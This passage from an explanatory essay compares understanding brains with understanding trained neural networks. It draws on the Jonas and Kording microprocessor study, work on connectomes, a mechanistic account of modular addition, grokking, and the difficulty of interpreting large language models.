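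There are two other reasons to be cautious about their argument. Lillicrap and Kording say people understand the training code because they can explain it to students and adapt it to new problems. But engineers can adapt a method without knowing why it works, and many features of training still have no accepted explanation. The comparison with brains is also uncertain. People can read the training code because people wrote it, but there was no evolutionary pressure for the brain's learning algorithm to be readable. Nielsen's genome arithmetic puts an upper limit on the length of that algorithm, but the limit is far above 100 lines.

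Some learned content is easy to read. Karpathy built his program in stages, and the first version has no neural network. It counts how often one symbol follows another in the list of names. With 27 symbols, that makes a table of 729 numbers, and anyone can see what each one means. A high entry for "u" after "q" means that "u" often follows "q". This version uses only the latest letter. The full program is more capable and can use all the earlier letters in a name, but its 4,192 weights are harder to read because they have no labels like "u" after "q".

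### A computer chip studied as if it were a brain

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) retells a long-running joke among biologists about how they would fix a radio. An engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist collects a hundred radios, cuts a transistor out of each, and records whether they buzz.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a more serious version of this test. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I, because engineers understand it completely. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. A separate team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the circuits and mapped the connections among all 3,510 transistors. The map was accurate enough that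 a simulation based on it could run old video games.

Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and treated the games as three kinds of animal behaviour. They could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain. They then applied standard neuroscience methods.

| Method | What it found | Why it explained little |
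|---|---|---|
| Removing transistors one at a time | Some were necessary for only one game | They do simple jobs such as helping to add, and none is specialised for a game |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few responded strongly to particular levels | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
| Comparing transistors in pairs | Most pairs were almost unrelated | Larger groups were strongly related |
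| Averaging activity over part of the chip | Rhythms that looked like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one part's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences between parts | It missed others |
| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This did not explain how the chip processes information |

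Removing transistors shows how easily such results can mislead. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. The remaining transistors, fewer than 400, mattered for some games but not others. A neuroscientist might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", although the chip was designed before that game existed.

The results for pairs are less surprising than they seem. Suppose two transistors switch on and off at random, and a third is on whenever exactly one of them is on. A study that compared only pairs would find no relation between any two of the three, even though the states of any two determine the state of the third.

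Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists may need better methods more than additional data. They admit that chips differ from brains in many ways, and that they used the methods naively. They also simulated only the start of each game, so much of the chip's work may be missing from their recordings. Removing transistors might have revealed more if the chip had done the same sum over and over.

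Some differences make the chip an easier test than a brain. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a good deal of randomness. Other differences might make it harder. Engineers designed the chip to run any program, so no part of it needs to correspond to anything in a game. Brains may have more specialised parts, although Jonas and Kording warn that this could be an illusion.

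The experiment also tested methods for finding patterns without a theory of what the chip was doing. Jonas and Kording accept that someone who guessed the right structure could check the guess fairly easily. For example, a researcher who suspects that a small circuit adds two binary digits can try all four combinations, expecting 1 and 1 to produce 0 with 1 to carry. But she can't make that guess unless she already knows about binary numbers. If the brain uses ideas that nobody has thought of yet, no amount of recording will by itself suggest the right experiment.

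Even a perfect understanding of the chip would not explain Donkey Kong, because the rules of the game are in a program that the chip reads from memory. The game resembles learned content in a brain, but brains are harder to study because learning changes the connections themselves. A map of an adult's brain would combine what evolution built with what the person has learned, with no labels to separate them.

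### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The chip's wiring diagram was enough to simulate it because the behavior of a transistor is known. Neurons are far more varied. One neuron may excite or inhibit the next, strongly or weakly. Suppose a map shows that neuron A connects to B, and B connects to C. Activity in A will tend to increase activity in C if both connections are excitatory, but reduce it if only one is. A map of ten connections that didn't show which were inhibitory would fit 1,024 different circuits.

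Neuroscientists have mapped the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of a fruit fly's brain, so this problem arises with real animals. Jonas and Kording thought the chip was closer to the worm than to a mouse in scale and specialisation. They note that disabling a single neuron can noticeably change how a worm or a fly behaves. Such a change is evidence that the neuron matters, but the chip shows that a part can be essential to a behaviour without being specialised for it.

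A wiring diagram can explain a great deal when the connections follow a simple pattern. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons with 25 million possible connections. Its wiring is so regular that its activity has only six dimensions, so six numbers describe the state of the whole network at any moment. Researchers can work out those dimensions, and how the activity moves through them, by watching the network respond to random noise. But this network is linear, which means that doubling the input doubles the response, and neither real neurons nor the networks that recognise photographs are linear.

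The same paper points out that researchers can know every connection in a trained artificial network, the activity of every neuron, the rule that changed the connections, and every example used in training. Biologists would very much like to have all this for a mouse. Yet researchers still have to decide what counts as understanding the network and which of these measurements they need.

### A network that adds like a clock

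Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of the computations inside it. One of its clearest successes came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and others worked out how a small network did modular addition, which is addition that starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number. On a clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2.

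The network used sines and cosines. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. A network can do this without ever calculating the angles themselves, because of two formulas that many people learn at school:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

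For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, the cosine is about −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87 for the sum, which is the position of 2 o'clock.

To choose an answer, a network can score each hour by the cosine of the angle between it and this position. The right answer scores 1, but the hours on either side score 0.87, so a small error could lead to the wrong choice. Adding another hand that moves five hours for every hour the first moves solves this problem. The neighbouring hours score −0.87 on that hand, so their total across both hands is 0, while the right answer's total is 2. No other hour has a total above 1.

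Lillicrap and Kording wrote that if people had a useful language for describing trained networks, they could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. The explanation of clock addition meets this test, since anyone who knows the two formulas can write a program that adds this way. They can also predict that the program will make more mistakes if someone removes one of the hands and adds a little noise. Nobody can do the same for a network that recognises cats.

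None of this was in the training code, which could equally have trained the network on another task. The network learned the method during training, and it turned out to be mathematics that people already knew. Researchers could therefore recognise it when they saw it, like someone who suspects that part of a chip is an adder. If a network used a method that no mathematician had described, people would probably take much longer to identify it.

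A network doesn't always find a method like this straight away. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a training run that a researcher forgot to stop before going on vacation. For a long time, the network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but then it suddenly began to get new ones right. Researchers call this grokking, and have found that the network's internal complexity usually falls when it happens.

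A general method can be simpler than memorisation. A network could memorise the 144 possible sums on a 12-hour clock, but a 100-hour clock would have 10,000 sums, while the two formulas would stay the same. Grokking therefore gives some reason to be less pessimistic than Lillicrap and Kording, who themselves allow that people can build good models where the world is simple. When a task has a short solution, training sometimes finds it, and people then have a chance of understanding what the network has learned. Grokking offers less hope for facts about balloons or birthdays, because they have no short solution.

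### Larger models

The network that learned clock addition did only that one tiny task. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude, a far larger model that can write essays and computer programs, adds numbers. Their method worked on only some of the prompts they tried. Those successes may also make the rest of the model look easier to understand than it is, because such a method is most likely to work where the computation is simplest.

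*Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* suggests that large models may do the same thing in many places, which would also make them harder to study. Some of the simplest experiments would then fail. If two circuits can each produce a behaviour, removing either one changes nothing, so someone who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. She has to remove both at once to find them. A computer could test all of the roughly 6 million pairs of transistors in the 6502 chip, but Kimi K3 has about 4 × 10²⁴ pairs of weights. If a behaviour had a thousand separate causes, even testing every pair would not reveal them.

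Researchers can reduce the problem by looking only at the weights a model uses at a particular moment. DeepSeek's larger V4 model uses only about 3 per cent of its weights for each token, but that is still 49 billion weights, which would take more than 1,500 years to read at one per second. Any explanation people could follow would have to describe large groups of weights together, as electrical engineers describe an adder without mentioning each transistor.

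Nobody knows whether large models have parts that people can describe in this way. Engineers gave the 6502 an adder because they needed to understand their own design, but training doesn't reward a network for being easy to understand. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework to connect them.

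In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording went further. They suggested that it may be impossible to understand a network trained on a complicated task in any meaningful way, and that researchers might start looking for a proof of this. But they also noted that many things that once seemed impossible turned out not to be, and that real brains may have features that make them easier to understand than artificial networks, such as more clearly separated parts. They added that a network trained on photographs must be vastly easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment they like.

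That last point is encouraging for people who study networks but discouraging for people who study brains. If researchers with complete access to an image-recognition network can't explain how it tells cats from dogs, neuroscientists with partial access to a brain are unlikely to explain how a person does it. Still, even if a whole network can't be explained, researchers may be able to explain many of the things it does.

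### What a finished network reveals about learning

Most of this evidence concerns what was learned. When researchers find out how a network adds, they are explaining something that training produced, using a method people had already written. Success or failure in explaining such networks would therefore not show whether people can find the brain's learning algorithm.

The one-weight learner shows why a finished network reveals little about how it learned. It would also end up at w = 2 with a step of 0.05 instead of 0.1, or if it divided y by x and stored the answer, so someone who saw only the final weight could not tell which method produced it. A single map of a brain likewise shows the connections at one moment but not the rule that changes them.

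Someone who watched the weight change would be much better off. Suppose she sees it rise from 0.92 to 1.028 when the learner receives the pair x = 1, y = 2. The error was 1.08 and the weight rose by 0.108, a tenth of the error, so she can infer a step of 0.1. She would need more examples to check the rule for other values of x, but she could find the whole rule this way.

Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists do something similar. They could record and disturb the signals that make connections change, and study the broad layout that genes are likely to specify, instead of mapping which neuron connects to which. In their view, neuroscientists should ask how the brain "learns to work" before asking how it works. This plan is sensible if the learning algorithm is the simpler part. But it is much harder to carry out with brains than with the one-weight learner, because a great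 many connections may change at once, and researchers don't know what error, if any, each change is meant to correct.

Kaarel would say that even if this plan succeeded, knowing the base would not explain the system built on it. Trained networks give his view some support. They might also acquire new ways of learning, as people do, and these would be in the weights, not the code. Researchers would then have to understand at least some of what a network has learned before they could fully explain how it learns.
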